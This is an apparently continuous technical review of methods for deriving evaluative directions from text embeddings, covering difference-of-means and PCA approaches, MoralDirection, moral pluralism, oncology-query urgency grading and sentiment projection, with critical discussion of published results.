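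Among 79,658 distinct queries, a language model found only 28 high-risk (grade 2) queries for medical urgency and two for psychological urgency. Řeháček and colleagues reserved all of these for evaluation. For training, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite real queries as higher-risk versions on the same topic, with instructions to preserve length and register. A second model graded each rewrite without being given the intended grade, and they kept only the rewrites whose grade it confirmed, 94 per cent for medical urgency and 90 per cent for psychological urgency. The topic-sensitivity axis used only real queries.

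Each direction is the average difference between the embeddings of grade-2 and grade-0 queries. When a grade-2 query had no matched partner, the researchers subtracted the average grade-0 embedding for its topic, or the average across all topics if its topic had none.

| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of differences | 427 | 395 | 553 |
| Subtracted a matched query | 79% | 54% | 0% |
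| Subtracted the topic's average | 21% | 41% | 18% |
| Subtracted the average of all topics | 0% | 5% | 82% |

A topic average still cancels the topic, but not the wording of each query. The construction therefore controlled for topic almost completely on the two urgency axes, but hardly at all on topic sensitivity.

Řeháček and colleagues also split the data by topic, so that no topic appeared in both the training and evaluation sets. With a random split, a direction could score well by separating topics, because queries about liver metastases tend to have high grades and queries about parking tend to have low ones.

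### Agreement with oncologists

Two oncologists independently graded 200 queries, 90 of them real, and then resolved their disagreements. The main results use the real queries and report quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares two sets of grades:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the grades) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The chance value comes from pairing the two sets of grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

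| Axis | Difference of means | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 | Ceiling: one oncologist against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On the urgency axes, the directions and the two smaller language models, both open-weight models from OpenAI, did not differ significantly in performance. The sample is too small to show that they perform equally well, because it can rule out only differences larger than 0.18.

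The direction's results are also somewhat optimistic, because Řeháček and colleagues tried 13 combinations of encoder and instruction and chose the best one for each axis using the same real queries on which they report results. They made no such selection for the language models.

For psychological urgency, the real queries mostly test whether the direction separates distress from its absence, because suicidal intent was too rare among them to test. In the wider evaluation pool, about 97 per cent of grade-2 queries for psychological urgency were synthetic, as were about 65 per cent of those for medical urgency. All the queries were short, in Czech and from one hospital's website. Said and colleagues found much lower stability in Yoruba than in English, which is a reason to test each new language separately.

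Another test used 28 real medical emergencies labelled by GPT-5.4. The direction gave none of them grade 0, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed eight. But the direction also gave grade 1 or above to 19.5 per cent of 133 harmless queries, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did so for none. Part of the direction's advantage therefore comes from its lower threshold for flagging queries.

In the matched pairs, risk may be confounded with machine-written style, because the low-risk queries are real and the high-risk ones are mostly machine-written. Řeháček and colleagues used different model families for the training rewrites and the evaluation set, but this is only a limited safeguard if Quaremba and colleagues are right that the direction for machine-written text is largely the same across settings. Agreement on real queries is stronger evidence that the direction measures risk, since machine style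 cannot explain why one human-written query scores above another. On medical urgency, the direction did about as well on real queries (0.65) as on synthetic ones (0.63).

### Testing for topic and wording

Řeháček and colleagues found that topic explained 12 per cent of the variance in scores for medical urgency and 22 per cent for psychological urgency, but 81 per cent for topic sensitivity.

In a shuffled-label control, the researchers assigned the grades to queries at random and rebuilt each direction. Performance fell to chance on all three axes, so the original results depended on the real grades. But this control cannot detect topic leakage, because shuffling also breaks the link between grade and topic. The topic-sensitivity direction passed the control even though its scores mostly followed topic.

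The counterfactual test is more informative. It compares how much a query's score moves when its grade changes with how much it moves when only its wording changes. Changing the grade moved scores 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing for medical urgency and 6.2 times as much for psychological urgency, and 94 to 99 per cent of the changes went in the expected direction. For topic sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9, and 78 per cent of the changes went in the expected direction. Adeola's results make the first two ratios more impressive, because they show that rewording can easily dominate the distance between whole embeddings.

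For a good–bad direction, the same test would compare "The nurse reported the error" with "The nurse concealed the error" and with "The mistake was something the nurse owned up to". Changing "reported" to "concealed" should move the score much more than the paraphrase does.

### Instructions to the encoder

Three of the four encoders accept an instruction before the text and process the two together, so the instruction can change which features of the text are prominent in the embedding. Řeháček and colleagues compared no instruction, one generic instruction for all axes, and a description of the particular axis. They always used the same instruction for the training pairs and the evaluation queries. The table gives the kappa for each combination.

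| Encoder | Instruction | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | None | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| | Generic | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| | Axis-specific | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Harrier-27B | None | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | Generic | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| | Axis-specific | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| gemini-embedding-2 | None | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
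| | Generic | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| | Axis-specific | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Not accepted | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Axis-specific instructions roughly doubled or tripled agreement on medical urgency. Effects on psychological urgency were inconsistent. The generic instruction gave the best result with Qwen but reduced agreement almost to chance with Harrier. Removing the negative clauses from the axis-specific instruction never improved a score by more than 0.02.

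An encoder may respond to an instruction without following its meaning. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested about 50 instructions on eight encoders, including smaller versions of Qwen3 and Harrier. Relevant instructions generally scored higher, but irrelevant ones often matched them, and with one encoder a string of random letters was among the best instructions for finding answers to science questions. At best, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right answer first 11.2 per cent of the time, and this fell to 3.8 per cent when the researchers added a paraphrase of each question to the possible answers.

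The generic instruction in *CG-Probes* partly tests whether the instruction's meaning mattered. With Qwen, the generic instruction left medical urgency at 0.34, while the axis-specific one raised it to 0.61, so the content probably did matter. With Gemini, the generic instruction alone produced more than half of the gain. Anyone who asks an encoder to attend to "whether the conduct is right or wrong" should also try an irrelevant instruction, and choose between the two using sentences that are not in the final test.

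### Why topic sensitivity failed

Řeháček and colleagues explain the weak result on topic sensitivity in two ways. A small neural network did no better than a linear classifier, and they think this suggests that the concept has no single direction. Elsewhere they attribute the weak result to a lack of matched pairs and say it is not evidence against such a direction.

The lack of pairs is the better-supported explanation. Most of the differences were between a sensitive query and the average grade-0 query, which was administrative. The resulting direction separated clinical from administrative text, which distinguishes grade 0 from grade 1 but does little to separate grade 1 from grade 2. If the problem were that sensitivity lies along several directions, the neural network should have improved by combining them. It did not, which suggests that the problem lies in the training data or in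 what the embeddings contain.

The labels may also have played a part. The oncologists initially disagreed on 101 queries, 100 of them over whether a physical emergency is itself a sensitive topic, and settled the disagreements with a rule. The ceiling of 0.82 is their agreement after applying that rule. The direction's kappa was 0.15 higher against GPT-5.4's labels than against the oncologists', so the direction partly reflected a different idea of sensitivity from theirs.

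The 81 per cent figure does not prove that the direction failed, either. Topic sensitivity depends on the subject of a query, so even perfect scores would vary mostly by topic. For the same reason, linear concept erasure, a standard remedy for missing pairs, would not work here. This method, used in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), finds the directions that carry an unwanted feature and removes them from the embeddings. Erasing topic would also remove much of topic sensitivity.

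Anchor pairs on much narrower topics could settle the question. For example, "How long does the operation take?" and "Will the operation leave me infertile?" are about the same operation but differ in emotional weight. If a few hundred such pairs still gave a poor direction, the case against a single direction would be much stronger.

Some evaluative concepts carry over between topics. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) left out one topic at a time and fitted 20 directions to sentences about the other topics that expressed sentiment or political leaning. In all 40 combinations of model, concept, layer and pooling, these directions captured more of the contrast in the missing topic than directions fitted to neutral sentences did. But a set of 20 directions is much more flexible than a single one, so the experiment doesn't show that one would be enough.

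Anchors for good and bad conduct should be easier to match by topic than anchors for topic sensitivity, because people can behave well or badly in almost any setting. Even a subject as one-sided as torture allows a matched pair, such as "The guard refused the order to torture the prisoner" and "The guard obeyed the order to torture the prisoner".

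## Finding the direction by principal components

Matched pairs require an opposite for every act, and many acts have no obvious one. The opposite of stealing could be giving, paying or leaving the thing alone. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need opposites, because it finds the direction along which a mixed set of embeddings varies most. This may be the evaluative direction if the set consists mainly of very good and very bad acts.

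Neither PCA nor the difference of means requires paired anchors, but for the difference of means someone has to label every anchor good or bad. PCA uses no labels, so a researcher can also include neutral acts such as travelling.

### The calculation

1. Embed all the texts and subtract their mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the centred embeddings.
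3. For any unit vector w, the variance of the texts' scores along w is wᵀΣw. The first principal component is the w that makes this variance as large as possible.
4. Divide that variance by the total variance in all directions. The result is the share of variance that the component explains.
5. To find the second component, repeat the search among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

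Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, where the first measures how good or bad an act is and the second measures bodily contact. After centring, "hug" lies at (2, 1), "thank" at (2, −1), "punch" at (−2, 1) and "slander" at (−2, −1). The variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0). It explains 80 per cent of the variance and separates the good acts from the bad ones without using labels.

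If the encoder represents bodily contact more strongly, so that the second coordinates become 3 and −3, the variances are 4 and 9. The first component is then (0, 1), which explains 69 per cent of the variance and gives "hug" and "punch" the same score. The difference of means points along (1, 0) in both cases.

Two equally large groups whose centres are a distance D apart add D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. With the values used earlier for the noise calculation (D = 0.3 and s = 0.8), that is 0.0225, while the total noise variance is 0.64. Any other direction with more than about 4 per cent of the noise variance will therefore rank above the good–bad direction. If the set is unbalanced, with 90 per cent of the texts good, the good–bad difference adds only 0.09D², or 0.0081, and a direction with under 2 per cent of the noise variance can rank above it.

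PCA also does not determine the sign of the direction, because w and −w give the same variance. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) obtained a first component on which "welcome" scored −7.9 and "smile" −7.4, so the good end was negative. A researcher has to check a few clearly good or bad texts and flip the direction if the good ones score lower.

When the anchor sentences come in pairs, researchers can run PCA on the difference within each pair, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did to find a gender direction. If every difference runs from bad to good, centring subtracts their average, which is the difference of means, and so removes the contrast the researcher wants. Reversing a random half of the pairs avoids this.

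### The Moral Choice Machine

The moral line of work began without PCA. Jentzsch and colleagues (2019) built the Moral Choice Machine, which puts an act into a question and checks whether the question's embedding is closer to a "yes" or a "no". For a question q, a positive answer a and a negative answer b, the score is:

cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

For murder, the question q might be "Should I murder people?", with answers a, "Yes, you should", and b, "No, you should not". The machine averages the score over ten such prompts, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". With unit-length embeddings, each score equals q · (a − b), so each prompt already defines a direction from refusal to assent. But the two answers also differ in the word "not", and the method assumes that an encoder places a question near its most fitting answer.

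Jentzsch and colleagues chose their verbs by comparing word vectors with two lists, one of pleasant words such as "rainbow", "vacation" and "honest", and one of unpleasant words such as "cancer", "poverty" and "murder". The verbs closest to the pleasant list became the "Dos", which included "picnic", "brunch" and "sightsee", and those closest to the unpleasant list became the "Don'ts", which included "rot", "suppurate" and "miscount".

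Schramowski and colleagues ran the machine on 50 Dos and 50 Don'ts with two encoders. Its scores correlated with closeness to the word lists at 0.73 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model from 2018, and at 0.88 with a sentence encoder based on BERT. They concluded that better language models have a better moral compass. However, the word lists measure pleasantness rather than duty, so the higher correlation shows only that BERT's scores follow pleasantness more closely.

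The same paper introduced the PCA version, which can score any phrase without a pair of answers. It put "kill people" and "become evil" at the bad end and "become a good parent" towards the good end. It also put travelling to Germany on the bad side and travelling to the United States on the good side. Schramowski and colleagues suspected that historical material in Wikipedia caused this.

### MoralDirection

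Schramowski and colleagues then developed the PCA version further, tested it against human judgements and named it MoralDirection. They explained the choice of PCA by the difficulty of pairing normative acts with non-normative ones. The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of verbs. The published list has 64, although the description of the method gives 54. It includes 24 clearly positive verbs (such as "smile", "thank" and "volunteer"), 24 clearly negative ones (such as "murder", "slander" and "pollute") and 16 others (such as "eat", "go", "help" and "lie").
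2. Insert each verb into the Moral Choice Machine's ten question templates.
3. Embed the questions with the BERT-based encoder, and average the ten embeddings for each verb.
4. Run PCA on the averages, and take the first component as the moral direction.
5. Project new phrases onto it, and divide by the largest absolute score, which belongs to "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

The templates keep everything but the verb constant. If the embedding of a question is roughly a verb vector plus a template vector plus noise, averaging over the templates gives every verb the same template component, and centring removes it. Averaging ten questions also reduces the noise from particular combinations of verb and template, such as the oddness of "Is it polite to murder?".

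The first component explained 25.64 per cent of the variance. This is not a majority, although Schramowski and colleagues call it one, but it is a large share for one direction. Sixty-four centred points span at most 63 dimensions, so the average component explains about 1.6 per cent. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained only 12.11 per cent and the second 7.86 per cent, so no single direction stood out.

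The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on the choice of verbs, so a large share does not show that the direction is moral. If most of the verbs are extremes, there will be a lot of variance between those extremes. Schramowski and colleagues tested this by drawing three sets of 64 verbs at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The first components explained 14 to 15 per cent of the variance, and their correlations with the students' judgements were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01, compared with 0.78 for the chosen verbs. In two of the three sets, then, evaluation was prominent enough for PCA to find it among verbs such as "draft", "fry" and "seal", but in the third the first component captured something else.

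A separate set of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the original list gave a component that correlated at 0.92 with the original one, so the direction is stable when the verbs change. But both sets came from the same lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, so the direction could be a stable measure of pleasantness.

### Agreement with human judgements

The 29 students in Darmstadt answered 117 questions. Of these, 23 contained a bare verb such as "kill", 82 added a context, as in "kill time", and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", whose evaluation depends almost entirely on the words that follow. Schramowski and colleagues then put the same questions to 234 crowd workers in ten countries. MoralDirection's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowd workers'. The second and third components barely correlated with human scores (0.03 and −0.01), which supports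 reading the first as the evaluative one.

These are strong results for a method that never used a human rating. They still leave nearly 40 per cent of the variance in people's answers unexplained, and many of the questions reuse verbs from the original list. The failures are clearest where a context changes the evaluation of the verb:

| Act | MoralDirection | Students | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
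| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

MoralDirection's score for having a gun in self-defence matches the students' exactly, probably by coincidence, though Schramowski and colleagues point to the agreement. Specifying self-defence as the purpose raised the students' score for having a gun by 0.2 and the crowd's by 0.4, but lowered MoralDirection's by 0.3. MoralDirection also rated eating meat almost as bad as eating humans. A plausible explanation is that the score partly adds up the associations of individual words, so "defend" adds an association with violence whatever its role in the sentence.

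MoralDirection did better on pairs of short statements from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios. It scored the more acceptable statement higher in 84 per cent of 966 pairs, where guessing would get half. In one pair, the first statement describes shooting at a paper target and the second describes shooting at a person the same distance away. Topic can't explain much of this result because the statements in each pair share most of their wording, but unpleasantness could explain some of it, since the worse statement is often the more unpleasant one.

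Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2. At each step, they removed candidate words that would take the text's score below a threshold. Unfiltered GPT-2 produced at least one highly toxic continuation for 9.82 per cent of prompts, and filtering with a threshold of zero reduced this to 1.17 per cent. A sentiment filter might have achieved a similar reduction, because insults and obscenities are unpleasant as well as wrong.

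### The multilingual replication

Hämmerl and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the method in five languages by machine-translating the verbs and questions. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model, and a separate model for each language. They first averaged the models' token vectors, then repeated the experiment after training the models further on labelled sentence pairs, as Reimers and Gurevych had done with BERT. The table gives the correlation with the scores from the crowd study.

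| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, averaged tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, averaged tokens | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Single-language models, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The method works in all five languages, but only with an encoder trained to represent whole sentences. Without that training, the largest variation among the verbs usually had nothing to do with evaluation. The crowd answered in English, so the correlation of 0.77 in Arabic measures agreement with that crowd, not with Arabic speakers.

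Hämmerl and colleagues also scored film subtitles in parallel translations and read the 500 pairs with the largest disagreements in each comparison. Single words often decided the score. "Traitors … like you!" got 0.72 from XLM-R in English, apparently because "like you" is usually friendly, while the German version got −0.39. *Pures Gift*, German for "pure poison", got 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". A German threat to strangle someone got 0.90, for no reason they could identify. Because they read only the largest disagreements, these cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

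Finally, they scored statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared the results with published answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. They first had to reword several items because negated statements and statements that condemned a bad act got scores with the wrong sign. Still, no model reproduced the average pattern of answers in any country. Scores differed between languages, but not in the way the human samples differed. MoralDirection can therefore separate "murder" from "thank" in Czech without measuring anything specific to Czech moral opinion.

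### One component and human wellbeing

All these studies started from lists of single verbs. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) instead applied PCA to whole scenarios. These came from the part of ETHICS on utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise wellbeing. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, and the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums.

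They embedded the training scenarios, standardised every coordinate and ran PCA. They then used the labels only to fit a logistic regression on the first component, to identify its pleasant end and set the threshold. With text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder, this single component ranked 73.7 per cent of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, trained on the full set of labelled examples, had reached 74.6 per cent.

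The two write-ups of the study differ on which method produced the best result. In the 2023 version, the best result came from running PCA on the differences between paired texts, while PCA on individual scenarios reached at most 68.4 per cent. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, report 73.9 per cent for the same encoder from individual scenarios with no added prompt. It is therefore unclear whether pairing helped this encoder, although it helped slightly on average across the models they tried.

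The accuracy of 73.7 per cent is also far from typical. The test set has about 5,000 pairs, so the result can't be due to luck, but it came from one encoder in a favourable set-up. The 2023 version covers 14 models and seven prompts. In the 2024 version, the first component's average accuracy was between 52.5 and 63.2 per cent, depending on the model family and the use of pairs. Using 300 components raised the averages to between 73 and 80 per cent. In most models, then, much of the relevant information lay outside the first component, and the labels were needed to find it.

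Even the one-component result involved some supervision, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose a dataset built around pleasantness. Crowd workers had written the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness was likely to account for much of the variance.

A more basic objection is that the benchmark represents human values poorly. It reduces wellbeing to how pleasant a situation would seem to a typical person from the United States, and it leaves out most of what people care about, such as keeping promises or being treated fairly. If a component predicts the benchmark's labels, that shows the encoder represents something correlated with a very simple theory of value, which few people would have doubted. Representing what people find pleasant is also different from being disposed to bring it about. Freire and colleagues concede that the benchmark is a narrow, crowdsourced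 view of ethics and may not capture long-term effects or varied emotional responses.

The objection refutes any claim that the component represents human values, but not the narrower finding that PCA can locate pleasantness in an ordinary encoder. That finding is mainly a warning for anyone building a moral direction, because if pleasantness can dominate the first component of thousands of everyday scenarios, it can also dominate the first component of a set of moral anchors.

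### Newer evidence on dominant directions

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports MoralDirection's assumption that evaluation is prominent, but weakens its assumption that the first component measures morality in particular. Kozlowski and Boutyline's Llama results extend the support for the first assumption to a far larger model than BERT. But those results concern Osgood's general good–bad dimension, so they add to the suspicion that a first component measures valence.

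The weaker assumption is that the direction of greatest variance carries meaning. In the models that Parupudi classed as crowded, the leading directions made similarity scores worse. In GPT-2, the first component of the raw vectors would consist almost entirely of the one dominant coordinate. Standardising the coordinates, as Freire and colleagues did, guards against this.

Crowding may also explain why Hämmerl and colleagues had so little success before sentence training. Multilingual BERT, which Parupudi classed as well spread, was one of the few models that worked without that training, with correlations of 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. But it failed in Arabic, Czech and German, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

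Researchers have moved towards averaging labelled texts. Lyngbaek, Said, Řeháček and their colleagues all built their directions from labelled sentences, and researchers who look for moral directions inside generating models can do the same. PCA also requires some labelled texts, to set the sign and check that the component is evaluative. If there are enough of them, the difference of means is better, because a strong but irrelevant direction can't displace the evaluative one. PCA is still useful for checking an anchor set. If the first component separates the anchors by topic or length, the set needs rewriting.

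### Is right and wrong a single dimension?

Every method so far gives an act one score between bad and good. Moral pluralists object that there are several basic values, a situation can involve more than one of them, and people weigh them differently. Suppose a student reports a friend for cheating, which scores +1 for fairness and −1 for loyalty. Someone who gives fairness a weight of 0.8 and loyalty 0.2 gets +0.6, while someone with the opposite weights gets −0.6. Using a single direction fixes the weights in advance, and in MoralDirection they depend on which verbs are in the list.

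Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, tested whether an encoder separates these values by itself. They used the five-foundation version of moral foundations theory, in which each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. Their data were 35,108 tweets about subjects such as the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy, which several annotators had labelled with these ten virtues and vices or as non-moral.

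They compared three versions of SimCSE, an encoder with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. The first was the standard version. They trained the second on the tweets without labels and the third on the tweets with labels, pulling together tweets with the same label and pushing apart tweets with opposite or unrelated ones. Then they embedded the words of a separate moral dictionary, clustered them and looked for the best-fitting number of clusters. Purity is the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster.

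| Encoder | Best number of clusters | Purity with ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0.56 |
| Trained without labels | 15 | 0.45 |
| Trained with labels | 9 | 0.71 |

Park and colleagues see the two clusters in the standard encoder as consistent with MoralDirection's division into dos and don'ts. Only the encoder trained with labels came close to the theory's ten elements, and they conclude that a pluralist embedding space requires human labels.

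The purity of 0.56 suggests that the standard encoder already held a fair amount of information about the separate values, but not as its most prominent structure, which is what clustering and PCA find. A researcher who wants a fairness direction can leave the encoder as it is and supply the labels through the anchors, with fair acts at one pole and unfair acts at the other. Izzidien and Stillwell tried this with their fairness vector.

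Training with labels also makes the space reflect peculiarities of the labelled texts. In the trained space, care was unusually close to purity, and betrayal to subversion. Park and colleagues found "god" in tweets about both care and purity, many of which were about hurricane relief, and "Obama" and "protest" in tweets about both betrayal and subversion. Part of the apparent relation between the values therefore came from the topics of the tweets.

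Taking more principal components would not solve the pluralist's problem either. PCA makes its components orthogonal, but caring acts also tend to be fair, so there is no reason to expect the second component to represent fairness and the third loyalty. Using a separate anchor set for each value allows the directions to overlap, and the cosine between two directions measures how much they overlap.

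## Scoring new texts along the direction

Whichever method produced the direction, a researcher embeds each new text in the same way as the anchors and computes its projection score. The researcher then standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the texts in the same order and makes the scores easier to read, because a score of 1.5 means that a text lies one and a half standard deviations above the average of its collection. But standardised scores depend on the collection, so if a researcher standardises the articles of two newspapers separately, both newspapers average zero and any difference between their averages disappears. To compare them, the researcher should standardise all the articles together, or use the mean and standard deviation of one reference collection for both.

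### Three ways to score a long text

A paragraph can describe both a kindness and a theft. A researcher can embed the whole paragraph and project the result, score each sentence and average the scores, or keep only the score of the most extreme sentence, which is the one farthest from zero. The three methods can disagree, as in this example with invented scores measured from a neutral point:

| Sentence | Words | Score |
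|---|---|---|
| Anna visits her father every Sunday. | 6 | 0.2 |
| Over the winter she repaired his roof, repainted the kitchen and drove him to all his hospital appointments. | 18 | 0.3 |
| Last week she stole his savings. | 6 | −0.6 |

The average is −0.03, which is almost neutral, while the most extreme sentence scores −0.6. The whole-paragraph score depends on the encoder, but mean pooling gives a rough idea of it. If each word were one token and had the same vector in the paragraph as in its own sentence, the paragraph's score before normalising would be the average of the sentence scores weighted by length:

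(6 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.3 + 6 × (−0.6)) / 30 = 0.10

The paragraph therefore counts as mildly good, neutral or clearly bad, depending on the method. A real encoder also adjusts each token's vector to its context, so the whole-paragraph score could be above or below 0.10.

The average sentence score is suited to judging a text's overall tone, and the most extreme score to finding serious wrongdoing. The extreme score needs a sensible zero point, because if every sentence has a positive raw projection, the sentence farthest from zero is always the best one, and the method can never pick out the theft. Extreme scores also grow with the length of the text. If sentence scores are independent and normally distributed around the neutral point, the most extreme of five sentences typically lies 1.5 standard deviations from neutral, and the most extreme of 20 lies 2.1. A long report may therefore look worse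 than a short one only because it has more sentences.

### Descriptions of depression and worry

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) compared the three methods on an existing dataset of 247 observations from 145 people, some of whom took part twice. Participants answered questions such as "Over the last two weeks, have you been depressed or not?" by choosing words from a list or by writing words, phrases or a paragraph. They also completed clinical questionnaires.

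Luongo and colleagues used the encoder all-roberta-large-v1 to build three depression axes by the difference of means. One axis used opposed words such as "happy" and "sad", and the other two used items from two depression questionnaires, the CES-D and the Zung scale. The table shows the correlations with a third questionnaire, the PHQ-9, which was not used for anchors.

| Answer and scoring method | Word axis | CES-D axis | Zung axis |
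|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Written words | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Written phrases | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Paragraph, embedded whole | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Paragraph, most extreme sentence | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Paragraph, average of sentences | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

For paragraphs, averaging the sentence scores worked best on all three axes, and embedding the whole paragraph worked worst. The word axis was almost useless on whole paragraphs, which supports using anchors that have the same form as the texts being scored. On worry, averaging and taking the most extreme sentence score performed more similarly, but both beat embedding the whole paragraph.

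The published correlations are somewhat higher than the raw ones because Luongo and colleagues divided each by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, a raw correlation of 0.72 would become 0.80. This correction doesn't affect comparisons within the table, since every entry uses the same questionnaire.

They also tested the axes against the CES-D, which might favour the axis built from its own items, but that axis gained about as much as the others. For chosen words, switching from the PHQ-9 to the CES-D raised results by 0.06 for the CES-D axis, 0.06 for the word axis and 0.05 for the Zung axis.

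Projection and VADER, a sentiment tool, did about equally well on words and phrases. On paragraphs, projection led by 0.22 to 0.28, but Luongo and colleagues used the best combination of axis and scoring method for projection, while VADER scored only whole paragraphs. When projection also scores whole paragraphs, still using the best axis, its lead falls to between 0.02 and 0.19. Much of the advantage therefore came from splitting the text into sentences, which might have helped VADER as well.

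### Concept vector projection

Lyngbaek and colleagues combine a difference of means with a projection score, a method they call concept vector projection. They wanted continuous sentiment scores for literature, where writers often convey feeling through concrete description and few emotional words. Their corpus, Fiction4, contains 6,300 sentences and lines of verse from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Ernest Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people rated the sentiment of each.

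The researchers labelled sentences as positive if their average rating was at least 7 out of 9 and as negative if it was 3 or below. They used 40 per cent of these as anchors and tested on the rest, along with all the neutral sentences. The encoder was paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, a mean-pooled model with 278 million parameters that handles Danish and English.

They compared the method with two word-list tools, VADER and Syuzhet, which they ran on machine translations of the Danish texts. They also tested classifiers that label a text positive, neutral or negative, and used the classifier's confidence to turn each label into a number. A positive label with confidence 0.67 became 0.67, and any neutral label became 0. The table gives rank correlations with the average human rating for some of these methods, and the correlation between human raters for comparison.

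| Method | All texts | Hymns | Fairy tales | Prose | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector projection | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| MeMo-BERT-SA, for Danish literature | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Syuzhet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VADER | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Between human raters | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

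Projection did best overall and in every genre except fairy tales. It scored 0.68 on the Danish texts combined, against 0.67 for MeMo-BERT-SA, but only tied with the XLM-RoBERTa classifier on the English texts, at 0.60. The method's main advantage is that one direction works in both languages.

Lyngbaek and colleagues write that projection matches or exceeds the agreement between raters in every genre, but in their own figures it falls slightly short on hymns and fairy tales. Exceeding that agreement would not make the method better than a person, because its scores are compared with an average of several ratings, which is less noisy than any single rating. If two raters correlate at 0.63, a perfect score could correlate at about 0.88 with their average, so a correlation of 0.66 leaves considerable room for improvement.

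The same direction also worked on EmoBank, a collection of letters, blogs, news, essays, fiction and travel guides. Across 8,870 sentences, projection scored 0.67 and the XLM-RoBERTa classifier 0.65. Projection had its largest advantage on fiction (0.64 against 0.56) but did worse than the classifier on letters (0.62 against 0.68), which suggests that the literary anchors biased the direction slightly towards literary expressions of feeling.

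### Is the score an even scale?

The classifier's scores bunch around three values, while projection scores form a smooth bell curve. A smooth distribution is useful for tracing how sentiment rises and falls through a novel, but it doesn't mean that a step from 0 to 1 represents the same change in sentiment as a step from 1 to 2.

Rank correlations cannot test whether the scale is evenly spaced because they depend only on order. Replacing the scores 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 8 and 27 would leave the rank correlation unchanged. Comparing distributions doesn't test this either. Luongo and colleagues found that standardised projection scores and questionnaire scores had similarly shaped distributions, but two unrelated sets of numbers can have identical distributions.

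In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) divided each of three corpora into negative, neutral and positive texts, with cut-offs one standard deviation below and above the average rating. They then computed each group's centroid and the vectors from negative to positive, from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive. If the neutral centroid lay on the line between the other two, all three vectors would point the same way.

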